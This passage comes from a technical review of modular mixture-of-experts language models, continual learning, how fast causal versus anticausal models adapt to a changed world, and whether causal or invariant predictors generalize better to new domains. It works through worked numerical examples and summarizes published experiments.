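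Full retraining still scores higher than BAR overall, mostly because of code, but BAR needs less training data for updates. If a company adds ten domains one at a time and retrains on everything so far at each step, it trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domains' worth of data. With BAR it trains on ten, although each expert takes somewhat more compute to train than a plain model. BAR's experts are also about as close to interchangeable parts as anything in this literature. Replacing an old code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. However, a new base model would require a new set of experts.

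Composition can fail badly, as the 6.5 in the table shows. Averaging weights relies on the models staying close to their common starting point, and long training on different subjects had moved these models too far apart. Without the extra domain text, averaging gave 36.9.

Routing failures are less visible. BAR scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active on each token, but 36.8 with three and 31.1 with one, no better than the original model. With one expert active, its math score was 12.2, about half the original model's. If the router reliably sent math problems to the math expert, one or two experts should have been enough. The experts are trained separately, but the finished model needs nearly all of them at once. FlexOlmo's developers had a similar problem when they used another language model to assign each question to a single expert. The average score was at most 40.8, well below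 the 46.7 they got by routing each token separately at every layer.

### What experts in language models specialize in

Ai2's experts have labels because people chose their training data. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the experts and the router learn together from the same text, and nobody assigns the subjects. If one expert still learned medicine and another law, engineers could extract them for reuse. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers. Some find experts for broad subjects, such as biology, while others find that experts mainly respond to surface features of the text. The paper argues that experts are narrower than either group suggests and do specific jobs, often within one subject.

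Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert handles a single subject. Using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simple features, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features covered. An expert with a single subject would cover one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would cover about 17. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average expert covered 11.3. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but each one handles several unrelated topics.

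One explanation is that the router chooses experts based on a token's internal state rather than its subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that it multiplies this state by a table of weights, so tokens with similar states must go to similar experts. Any specialization comes from how the whole model represents text. Understanding what an expert does would therefore require understanding those representations first, which is an unsolved problem in monolithic networks too.

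*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides by examining the neurons within experts. In six models, the researchers identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. The specialized neurons were scattered across experts that also served other subjects, though some experts held a disproportionate number of them. A model can thus have specialized parts that don't line up with its modules.

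Experts are hard to separate from an ordinary model without losing accuracy. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of such a model's experts that a given subject used most, and accuracy on exam questions fell by about 10 percentage points. Grouping tokens by the experts they used gave categories like "prepositions" and "definite articles", which every subject needs.

They then changed the training so that reusable groups of experts would form. For each document, their model EMO averages the router's weights over all the tokens to select a pool of experts, and every token has to choose from that pool. The designers supply no subject labels. The pool's size varies at random so that the model also learns to work with small groups. After training on a trillion tokens, EMO lost only about 1 point when using only a quarter of its experts and 3 points when using an eighth.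 Its groupings now corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics.

Developers usually penalize uneven use of experts to prevent collapse. If the penalty covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens toward many different experts, which works against the shared pool. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the same pressure may explain why ordinary experts end up with such mixed topics. EMO depended on applying the penalty across a much larger set of documents, which lets different documents use different experts.

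EMO did slightly worse than a matching ordinary model on four of five test suites when both used all their experts. It is also a small model, with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token. In an early test of updating, the researchers trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back among the full 128. The full model improved, but less than the group had on its own.

### Learning one task after another

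A network that learns tasks in sequence tends to lose old skills (catastrophic forgetting). In principle, a module keeps its skills if nobody changes it. FlexOlmo comes fairly close to this ideal. Its news expert scored 46.5 on general multiple-choice questions when tested alone, compared with 68.7 for the public model, but the joined model scored 70.8.

BAR shows that keeping the old module is not always enough to preserve its skills. When Morrison and colleagues trained a math expert on math examples alone, the combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7, even though the original feed-forward networks remained. The router could send ordinary conversation through the new expert, and some of the shared layers had changed. Mixing general examples into the training brought the score back to 40.9, but replaying old kinds of data also protects monolithic networks. The new skills interfered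 little with one another. The math score was 57.9 when math was the only added expert and 56.2 after the other three were added.

Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *From IID to the Independent Mechanisms Assumption in Continual Learning*, expect modules to help more with transfer than with forgetting. A monolithic network can often limit forgetting by replaying old examples or by penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. But if a new task combines a familiar operation with an unfamiliar one, a modular network should only have to learn the unfamiliar one. The adapter library's large advantage when data is scarce fits this, at least for related tasks.

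The results of their own experiment are less clear. A modular network and a monolithic one learned simple arithmetic operations over five tasks, and the monolithic network was penalized for changing important weights. The modular network started with much larger errors than the monolithic one and finished with about the same error. The researchers did not separately measure how quickly the modular network learned operations that shared parts with earlier ones.

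The networks differed when an old rule changed. In later tasks, "addition" meant (x₁ + x₂)/5 instead of x₁ + x₂. Only the modular network adapted; it could update the module for addition and keep the others. The penalty that had protected the monolithic network from forgetting now kept it from unlearning the old rule.

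## Whether a causal model adapts faster to a changed world

When the meaning of "addition" changed, Ostapenko and colleagues' modular network could update one module and keep the rest. The causal view also predicts that such updates stay small when modules run from cause to effect, so a learner built this way should adapt to a changed world faster than one whose modules run from effect to cause. Bengio and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing two models with two modules each, so their comparison tests causal structure, not modular architecture. Later work has confirmed the prediction for some kinds of change and contradicted it for others.

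### The zero-gradient argument

Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient for a module is zero on data from the changed world if three conditions hold:

- The module learned its conditional distribution correctly before the change.
- Its inputs are the true direct causes of the variable it predicts.
- The mechanism it models did not change.

The umbrella example shows why. The causal learner's module gives an open umbrella a probability of 0.9 on rainy days. The wet season brings many more rainy days, but people still open umbrellas on 90% of them. Training pushes the module's score up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on nine rainy days in ten and down by 0.9 on the tenth, so the pushes cancel. The anticausal learner's module gives rain a probability of 0.69 when umbrellas are open. The true probability is now 0.93, so the pushes average 0.24 upward and the module has to change.

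The pushes cancel only on average. After a handful of unusual days, even a correct module will drift a little.

Only the modules for changed mechanisms should therefore need relearning. If each variable has ten values and only the cause's distribution changes, the causal model has 9 parameters to relearn and the anticausal model has 99, as counted earlier. Bengio and colleagues combine this count with a rule of thumb from learning theory that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. They add that a partly correct causal graph should bring part of the benefit, since each correct module for an unchanged mechanism can stay as it is.

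To test the argument, they generated 100 random distributions for a cause and its effect and trained both models thoroughly on each. For each one, they then replaced the distribution of the cause in 100 different ways, for 10,000 runs in total, and let both models learn from the new data one example at a time. The causal model adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then shrank until the two models were equally good.

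### Adaptation speed as a signal for causal direction

If the correct model adapts faster, a researcher who does not know the causal direction can look for the model that adapts faster. Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure, the *meta-transfer objective*:

1. Train a model for each direction, A → B and B → A, on plenty of data from the original distribution.
2. Change a mechanism without telling the learner which one, and draw a short run of new examples.
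3. Have each model predict every example before learning from it, and multiply the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Call the products L(A→B) and L(B→A).
4. Raise or lower the belief p that A causes B, according to which product is larger.
5. Repeat with a new change.

The fourth step uses gradient descent on the quantity

R = −log[p × L(A→B) + (1 − p) × L(B→A)]

where p = σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) and γ is the number that the procedure adjusts. The gradient is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two products. Suppose γ starts at 0, so that p = 0.5, and the A → B model gave the new examples a probability 7.4 times as high as the other model did. Then Δ = 2, σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the gradient is −0.38, so the update raises γ and with it the belief that A causes B.

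Short runs work best, because later examples provide little information about the causal direction. The belief in the correct direction approached 1 within 500 runs, whether the variables had 10 values or 100. The procedure also worked with continuous variables.

In all of these experiments, A caused B and only the distribution of A changed. Bengio and colleagues noted that the causal model's advantage would have been smaller if the mechanism that produces B from A had changed, but they did not test that case.

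### Distance instead of parameter count

Rémi Le Priol, Bengio and two colleagues filled this gap in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They began by pointing out that parameter counting proves nothing about speed, because the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not depend on how many parameters have to change. For the kind of model in question, the expected error after T new examples is at most

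(δ/a + aB²) / (2√T)

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The number a sets the size of the learning steps, and B limits the size of the gradient and is the same for both models. The models differ in δ, the squared distance between a model's starting parameters and the nearest parameters that fit the new world. δ can be smaller when a hundred parameters each have to change slightly than when ten have to change a lot. With the best choice of a, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to δ.

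Le Priol and colleagues then worked out δ for a cause and an effect with K values each. If the distribution of the cause changes,

δ(anticausal) ≥ K × δ(causal)

The proof uses Bayes' rule. In the umbrella example, when the chance of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the odds of rain rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. The odds of rain given an open umbrella also rise sixfold, from 2.25 to 13.5, and so do the odds given no umbrella. The causal model makes this change once, while the anticausal model must make it for each value of the effect and also correct its overall frequency of umbrellas. On the logarithmic scale that these models use, δ is about 1.6 for the causal model and 4.1 for the anticausal one. The ratio is 2.6, and the theorem guarantees at least 2.

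Counting parameters therefore gave the right answer in this case, but for an incomplete reason. The better argument is also incomplete, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model with a larger δ could still learn faster. In simulations, however, the models that started farther away tended to have larger errors after 100 examples.

### When the effect changes

The second result concerns an intervention that gives the effect a new distribution and cuts it off from the cause. In this case,

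δ(causal) − δ(anticausal) = (K − 1) × (‖s* − c‖² − R²)

Here s* is the list of scores that describes the effect's new distribution. The center c and the radius R depend only on the distribution before the change. The causal model has a shorter distance to cover if s* lies inside the ball of radius R around c, and the anticausal model does if s* lies outside it.

Suppose people in the dry season start opening umbrellas with some fixed probability whatever the weather. With the earlier numbers, the causal model is closer under the formula if that probability is between about 0.39 and 0.93, and the anticausal model is closer otherwise. At 0.26, the old overall rate, the anticausal model has the right frequency of umbrellas and only needs to learn that they no longer indicate rain. The causal model has to change both of its umbrella probabilities, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.26.

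The anticausal model does best when the two variables were unrelated to begin with. It then has to learn the effect's new distribution only once, while the causal model has to relearn it for every value of the cause, which is the reverse of the first theorem.

How often each case occurs in a simulation depends on how the researchers generate the original distributions. Le Priol and colleagues generated them in two ways, with K = 20. Their *dense prior*, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, draws each conditional distribution evenly from all possible ones. Their *sparse prior* produces distributions with most of the probability on a few values. They drew 100 distributions from each prior and tuned the learning rate separately for every model. They also added a third model that stored the joint distribution directly, without a causal direction.

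| What changed | Dense prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Causal model much faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect | Anticausal model faster | No consistent winner |
| Both kinds of change, averaged | Causal model faster | No consistent winner |
| The effect's distribution for one value of the cause | Joint model slightly ahead | Causal and joint models slightly ahead |

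The last row doesn't fit the original argument well. The change is very small, since it alters the effect for only one value of the cause. The causal model should have a large advantage by parameter count, because it would have to update about 20 numbers and its rival 420. But the distances are similar, and no large advantage appeared. However, the test was hard for every model, and errors barely fell in the time available, so it might have missed a real difference.

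The dense prior also makes the overall distribution of the effect flatter than that of the cause, because the effect's distribution is an average over many conditional distributions. With ten values per variable, anyone who knows how the distributions were sampled can use this difference to identify the cause from observations alone, with an error rate of about one in a thousand. The data in the original experiments were therefore asymmetric before any intervention. Under the sparse prior, which removes this asymmetry, the causal model's lead after a change in the cause was much smaller.

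Le Priol and colleagues also tried normally distributed variables with ten dimensions each. The causal model adapted slightly faster when the cause changed, and the two models adapted equally fast when the effect changed.

### What the meta-transfer objective picks up

If the anticausal model can adapt faster, a procedure that infers causal direction from adaptation speed can give the wrong answer. Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery in the Bivariate Categorical Case*, tested this by varying the share of interventions that changed the effect rather than the cause. They used variables with five values and a version of the sparse prior. When only the cause changed, Bengio and colleagues' procedure found the right direction. As more interventions changed the effect, the probability it assigned to the right direction fell.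 With an even split, that probability never came close to 1. Le Priol and colleagues saw no such reversal under the sparse prior, but Schwabe and colleagues used fewer values and did not restore the original distribution between interventions.

They trace the problem to how far each variable's own distribution shifts. When only the cause's distribution changes, the effect's never shifts more than the cause's, as measured by KL divergence, so the variable that shifts more is usually the cause. To show how well this clue works by itself, they built a model that takes no input and can learn only the overall frequencies of one variable or the other, not how the two are related. It still settled on the correct direction when the changes were mostly to the cause, but on the wrong one when they were mostly to the effect.

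Another method, ENCO, found the right causal direction for every mix of interventions that included some on the cause. For each variable except the one the experimenter has just changed, it tests whether adding the other as an input improves predictions, rather than comparing two complete models. This requires knowing which variable was changed, whereas Bengio and colleagues' procedure was meant to work without that knowledge.

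### Adding a third variable

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the very simple two-variable case by adding a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. The learner can observe this attribute, unlike a hidden confounder. Both of the paper's models start from the distribution of this attribute and differ only in the direction between the other two variables.

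If only the attribute's distribution changes, for example because a bank starts to serve more women, the two models adapt equally fast, because both store that distribution in the same way and need to update nothing else. If the cause changes, the causal model again has an advantage of a factor of K. If the attribute and the cause change together, the causal model still starts closer to the new distribution, but its lead in the simulations was smaller. When the effect changed, the anticausal model usually adapted faster.

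Lin and colleagues repeated the simulations with starting distributions taken from two real datasets, one of colored handwritten digits and one of census records. However, neural networks supplied the values of the effect, and the researchers simulated every change. The agreement across the three sets of results therefore mainly confirms the mathematics, and is weaker evidence about the real world than the use of real datasets suggests.

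### Ten or twenty variables

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, ran a broader comparison on artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. Every model had a separate small network for each variable, which predicted that variable from some of the others. The models differed in which inputs the networks could use:

- In the causal model, each network saw only the direct causes of its variable. One version received the true graph and another had to learn it.
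- In the anticausal model, each network saw only the direct effects.
- In the "skeleton" model, each network saw both.
- In the models that Scherrer and colleagues call monolithic, each network saw all the other variables. One of these had practiced adapting to changes during training, a technique called meta-learning.

The label "monolithic" is misleading here because these models also have one module per variable. The experiment compares ways of choosing inputs, so it cannot show what modular architecture contributes.

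After training on 1,000 examples, the models had to adapt to a system in which an intervention had set one variable at random. The causal, anticausal and skeleton models all adapted considerably faster than the models that used every input, which overfitted when new examples were scarce, sometimes after a single update. The causal model was only slightly faster than the other two restricted models.

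Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving each network a few relevant inputs. Getting the causal direction right added little to adaptation speed, even though the anticausal model had every direction wrong.

Causal direction mattered more before any adaptation. The skeleton model had the best average accuracy, because effects often carry useful information about their causes. But it and every other model that used effects as inputs failed badly at predicting the direct causes of the variable set by the intervention. A network that estimates a patient's temperature from a thermometer reading would fail in the same way if someone held the thermometer against a radiator. The causal model's accuracy did not drop on these variables, because it predicted them without using their effects.

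Scherrer and colleagues also measured how much each module changed during adaptation. In the causal model, the large updates were mostly in the module for the altered variable, as expected from the zero-gradient argument. In the models with all inputs, many other modules also changed a lot. When new examples were scarce, the causal model adapted even better if training updated only the affected module, or updated each module in proportion to how badly it fitted the new data.

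### Familiar mechanisms in new places

In all these tests, the variables keep the same roles and at most one or two distributions change. A new task may instead use familiar mechanisms in a different arrangement. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with digits, using arithmetic modulo 10. The outcome is X₁ − X₂ plus some noise in the old domain, and X₃ − X₂ plus the same noise in the new one. No choice of inputs predicts the outcome in the same way in both domains. Yet the mechanism, noisy subtraction, is the same, so a learner that stored it as a separate module only needs to connect it to different inputs.

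They prove an error bound with two parts. The first covers mechanisms already present in the old domain and shrinks as the old data grow. The second covers new mechanisms and shrinks only with more examples from the new domain, so even one new mechanism slows adaptation.

That result assumes that the learner knows both causal graphs and which mechanisms match. Without this knowledge, the learner can build a predictor for every possible arrangement and keep whichever does best on held-out examples from the new domain. The paper estimates that adaptation stays fast as long as the number of steps in the arrangement is at most on the order of the cube root of the number of new examples, or about ten steps for a thousand examples.

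The available modules therefore matter a great deal. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000, the construction that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe takes about 3,000 steps with modules for maximum, minimum and subtraction. It takes about 30 if the old domain also contains a mechanism for taking remainders.

In the simulations, the variables had ten possible values. With about five new examples that showed the intermediate steps, the search did as well as a learner that knew the right arrangement. It needed about 15 examples if the intermediate steps weren't shown. When the last step was a kind of multiplication that the old domain lacked, the search did no better than learning from the new examples alone, and pooling the old and new data was much worse than either.

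On the common-divisor task, the search nearly matched the informed learner after about 20 examples, while a learner restricted to the new domain was still behind after 1,000. Trying every arrangement quickly becomes impractical, but a version that used gradient descent instead recovered only about half of the advantage at 1,000 examples.

Two papers on world models, which predict how an environment changes over time, report similar benefits. The model in *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) identifies which mechanisms have changed and relearns only those, and it needed less data than the comparison models. *SPARTAN* (2024) adds that the causal graph should depend on the situation, because a single graph for all situations contains many links that are irrelevant at any given moment.

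### Conditions for an advantage

A causal model has a provable initial advantage in adapting when its graph is right, it learned the old mechanisms well, and the distribution of a cause changes. This advantage matters most when new examples are scarce. If the effect changes instead, the outcome depends on the old and new distributions, and the anticausal model often adapts faster. In larger systems, a learner can get most of the gain in speed by choosing its inputs well, without knowing the direction of causation.

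None of this requires the learner to keep its causal knowledge in separate modules. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a result in the opposite direction, that any agent able to adapt to such local changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem is about what the agent has learned, so it could apply to a monolithic network too.

It remains unclear how often real changes are of the favorable kind. Researchers simulated the changes in the tests with two or three variables, and in those of Scherrer and colleagues and of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim. They also supplied the causal variables, except in one test where Bengio and colleagues gave their learner two mixtures of the cause and the effect, made by rotating the pair through an unknown angle. The meta-transfer objective found an angle that separated them again, though the learner had only that one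 number to find. The angle matters because, if it is off by 45 degrees, each variable is an equal mixture of cause and effect and neither direction adapts faster.

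## Whether predictors based on causes hold up better in new domains

A model that adapts quickly still needs some data from the new domain, and often there is none. A hospital that buys a classifier, for example, has to use it from the first patient. For such cases, proponents of the causal view recommend a predictor that uses only the direct causes of the outcome, because the mechanism that produces the outcome should stay the same even if everything else changes. This claim is about causal structure, not modularity, and most of the predictors that researchers have tested are regressions, collections of decision trees or monolithic networks.

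### The worst case and its price

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate the idea with a simplified model of skin cancer. The outcome Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + U

X₃ := Y + U₃ + t

X₄ := Y + U₄

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the old domain, t is zero. In the new domain, patients have a different skin tone, which shifts the first symptom by t.

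A predictor that uses only the causes predicts Y by adding them up. Its average squared error is 1 in both domains, which is the variance of the noise in Y. A predictor that uses all four inputs predicts Y as (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, and its error in the old domain is 1/3. In the new domain, its predictions are too high by t/3 on average, so its error is 1/3 + t²/9.

Since t can be any size, the second error has no upper limit. Neither does the error of any other predictor that puts any weight on a symptom or the wrong weight on a cause. If a predictor multiplies X₁ by 0.9 instead of 1 and someone sets X₁ to 100, the prediction is off by 10. Only the predictor with the true weights on the causes, and no weight on anything else, has a limited error under every intervention on the inputs.

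Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general form of this result. The causal predictor is the one with the smallest value of

max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))]

where Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce. The result assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome. It also assumes that the new domain differs from the old one only through interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism behind the outcome is unchanged. Finally, it allows those interventions to be arbitrarily large.

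The predictor that does best under the worst shift can do poorly under milder ones. In the skin cancer model, the predictor with all four inputs predicts better than the causal one until t reaches √6, about 2.45 times the standard deviation of the symptom's noise. Nastl and Hardt found much the same in their own simulations, where using all inputs gave the best accuracy in new domains except when the shift was strong and affected only the outcome's effects.

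### Effects that are safe to keep

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability* offers a less drastic option. Researchers can use it to work out which quantities in a new domain they can calculate from data in the old one, if they have the causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that differ. They add a node to the graph with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism has changed. A set of inputs gives an invariant predictor if the outcome is independent of the new node given those inputs.

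Kostin and colleagues describe how to find the most informative such set when there are no hidden confounders. Their method drops every effect of the outcome whose own mechanism has changed, along with everything downstream of that effect, and keeps the rest. In the skin cancer model, this removes X₃ and keeps X₁, X₂ and X₄. The resulting predictor has an error of 1/2 for every value of t, half the error of a predictor that uses only the causes. Its error is also lower than the full predictor's once t exceeds about 1.22.

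The best invariant predictor here therefore uses a symptom. Causes remain reliable predictors under any intervention on the inputs, but other inputs may also be reliable under the changes that actually happen. Using this method requires knowing the causal graph and which mechanisms have changed. Even with this knowledge, if there are hidden confounders, there can still be up to 2^(d/4) candidate sets for d inputs, or 1,024 for 40 inputs.

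### Searching for invariance in the data

If the causal graph is unknown, a learner can look for relations that hold across several training domains. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, finds every set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the training domains. It then keeps only the inputs that appear in all of these sets. Under the method's assumptions, every input it keeps is a direct cause of the outcome.

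The method can still mislead. If only X₁ differed between two training domains in the skin cancer model, every set that contains X₁ would pass the test, so the method would return X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause, but a predictor that uses only X₁ fails badly if X₂ shifts in the new domain.

Choosing among individual inputs makes little sense for images, where each input is a pixel. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which learns a representation φ(x) of the input and a classifier f that works on it. IRM minimizes the total error over the training domains on the condition that the same f is the best possible classifier for φ(x) in every domain. If a grassy background indicates a cow 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, the best classifier would use grass differently in each, so φ should leave it out.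 In practice, programs replace the condition with a penalty whose weight the user has to choose.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, tested IRM and a range of rival methods on image data and found that none reliably beat empirical risk minimization. Their networks were small by current standards, but Josh Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in tabular data in a 2023 benchmark.

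Newer results also show little difference between ordinary training and IRM. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested both methods on three of the image collections from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. In new domains, ordinary training averaged 62.2%, 74.3% and 56.5%, and IRM averaged 62.2%, 74.5% and 56.1%.

Behnam and Wang attribute failures in new domains to methods that enforce the wrong kind of invariance. If the outcome causes the inputs, the distribution of φ(x) for a given outcome should be the same in every domain. If the inputs cause the outcome and share a hidden confounder with other inputs, the distribution of the outcome for a given φ(x) should be the same in every domain. Under a third causal graph, the overall distribution of φ(x) should stay constant. IRM always enforces the second condition.

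One test used colored digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Color matched the right answer in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. In the test domain, it matched in only 10%, so a classifier that relied entirely on color would score 10%. Ordinary training scored 27.2% and invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 21.3%. Behnam and Wang attribute this to the wrong invariance, since in their account the digit's class causes its color.

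The evidence for that explanation is weak. Scores varied by 11 to 13 points between the five runs, about twice the gap between the two methods. A rival method that enforced the supposedly right invariance scored lowest, at 10.3%. The domains also differ only in how color relates to the class, so a representation of shape alone would satisfy all three conditions, and none of them is wrong for this task. More likely, training did not find such a representation.

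Behnam and Wang's method, which chooses among the three conditions during training, scored 45.2%, the best result but still below the 50% expected from guessing. They also chose the weight of the penalty using the test domain. Their method came first on all three image collections when most of the network was frozen. In one test where they trained the whole network, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM.

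### Sixteen tasks with real people

A method such as IRM can fail because it doesn't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes themselves. They collected 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with readable columns, or *features*, such as age and occupation, so the researchers could consult medical and social research on what causes what.

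The researchers called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. A wider group, the *arguably causal* features, also included features that plausibly influence the outcome and features that may both influence it and be influenced by it. In five tasks, they could also identify *anticausal* features, which the outcome influences.

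For diabetes, four of the 25 features counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal group had 17 features, including body weight and diet. Diet was only arguably causal because people often change how they eat after a diagnosis. The six anticausal features included high blood pressure and heart disease. The training and test domains differed by race. For income, four of the 23 features counted as causal: age, sex, race and place of birth. The arguably causal group of 15 added features such as occupation and education. The models were tested on data from New England after training on data from other parts of the United States.

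For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed to handle changes in domain. They tuned each method with 50 trials on data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16. The differences varied widely in size. On Nastl and Hardt's plot for diabetes, accuracy in the new domain runs only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, even including a predictor that always gives the most common answer. On the plot for income, the scale runs from about 60% to 80%.

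Causal features gave lower accuracy and rarely made it more stable in new domains. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features. The reverse happened only for deaths in hospital, where the causal model's accuracy was stable because it predicted the most common answer.

Anticausal features alone were no better than a constant guess in the old domain, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

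Using algorithms to find the causes didn't help. Invariant causal prediction returned an answer in one of six tasks, and a classic causal discovery algorithm did so in four of 14. The classic algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is an effect. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and similar methods never improved on standard models with the arguably causal features.

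Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mainly to check whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed one causal feature at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The result differed on only one task, predicting whether students would solve a problem in an online course. There, models did better at new schools without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so the exception gives little support to the view that causal predictors transfer better.

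The two researchers do not dispute the worst-case theorem, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. They also suggest a reason why ordinary training does well. If domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor for one is the best for all.

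The paper mentions a case in which causal knowledge should matter. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would send home the patients who most needed treatment. Following the model's advice would change how patients are treated, and none of the 16 tasks tests that kind of change.

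### Causes that had shifted too

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study tested the wrong features. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps, along with Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how each feature's relation to the outcome differed between domains. Nastl and Hardt had labeled many of the features with the largest shifts as causal, such as race and place of birth for income. Many features not labeled causal had barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders were present.

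A third possibility arises if the shift is measured one feature at a time. In the skin cancer model, the relation between Y and X₁ alone changes whenever the average of X₂ changes, even though the mechanism that produces Y stays the same. The theorem guarantees stability for the full set of direct causes, not for each one separately.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins. They generated the outcome from a causal feature x and a group of other features r:

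y = ax + s × (b · r) + noise

In training, s was 1. The model with all features was more accurate when s stayed at 1 in the test, and the model with x alone was more accurate when s changed to −1. If x and r are independent and centered on zero, the noise has variance 1, and b · r has variance v, then the causal model, which uses only x, has a mean squared error of 1 + v in both tests. The full model's error is 1 when s is 1 and 1 + 4v when s is −1, because its predictions are then off by twice b · r.

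However, if we read this formula as a structural equation, r is a direct cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation therefore supports the undisputed point that stable features predict better than unstable ones, but it doesn't show that causes are the stable features.

The reply explains how the theory and the benchmark results can both be correct, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose features for a new domain. Two researchers consulted the medical and social science literature and still picked features whose relation to the outcome shifted. Measuring such a shift requires labeled data from the new domain.

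### When a hidden confounder changes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) develops the explanation based on hidden confounders. For instance, a state's economic policy may influence both household incomes and who receives food stamps, but it will not appear among the features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of poor households receive food stamps under generous policies and 40% under strict ones. In the training domain, three quarters of poor households live under generous policies, so the share that receives food stamps is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70%. In the new domain only a quarter do, and the share is 50%. The relation between poverty and food stamps has changed even though every mechanism is the same. A predictor trained in the first domain that used only poverty as a cause would still predict 70% for poor households in the new domain, which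 is 20 percentage points too high.

A feature that carries information about the local policy would help predict whether a household receives food stamps, even if it has no influence on that outcome. This may be why adding non-causal features improved accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with a feature within every domain, but a model trained on the pooled data learned the opposite relationship. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) produced a similar error. The pooled model learned the correct direction when it was also given summary statistics of the feature in each domain, such as its average, and adding a feature influenced by the hidden confounder made it more accurate still.

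Reddy and colleagues offer a proof that a learner facing such shifts needs domain-specific relations. They measure quality by I(Y; Ŷ), the information that the predictions Ŷ carry about the outcome. For domains E that differ in a hidden confounder of both inputs and outcome, they derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term is the information that the representation φ(X) carries about the outcome within each domain. The second is the part of that information that the predictions fail to use. No term rewards invariance, so they conclude that learning the relations within each domain works better than enforcing a single invariant predictor.

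The proof covers less than this. When the inputs cause the outcome, it relies on two inequalities:

I(φ(X); E | Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E)

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ(X))

By a standard identity, I(φ(X); E) − I(φ(X); E | Y) always equals I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X)). The first inequality makes this difference at most zero and the second makes it at least zero, so it must be zero. The formula holds in that special case, but not for hidden confounding in general. The food stamp example supports the practical advice better than the theorem does.

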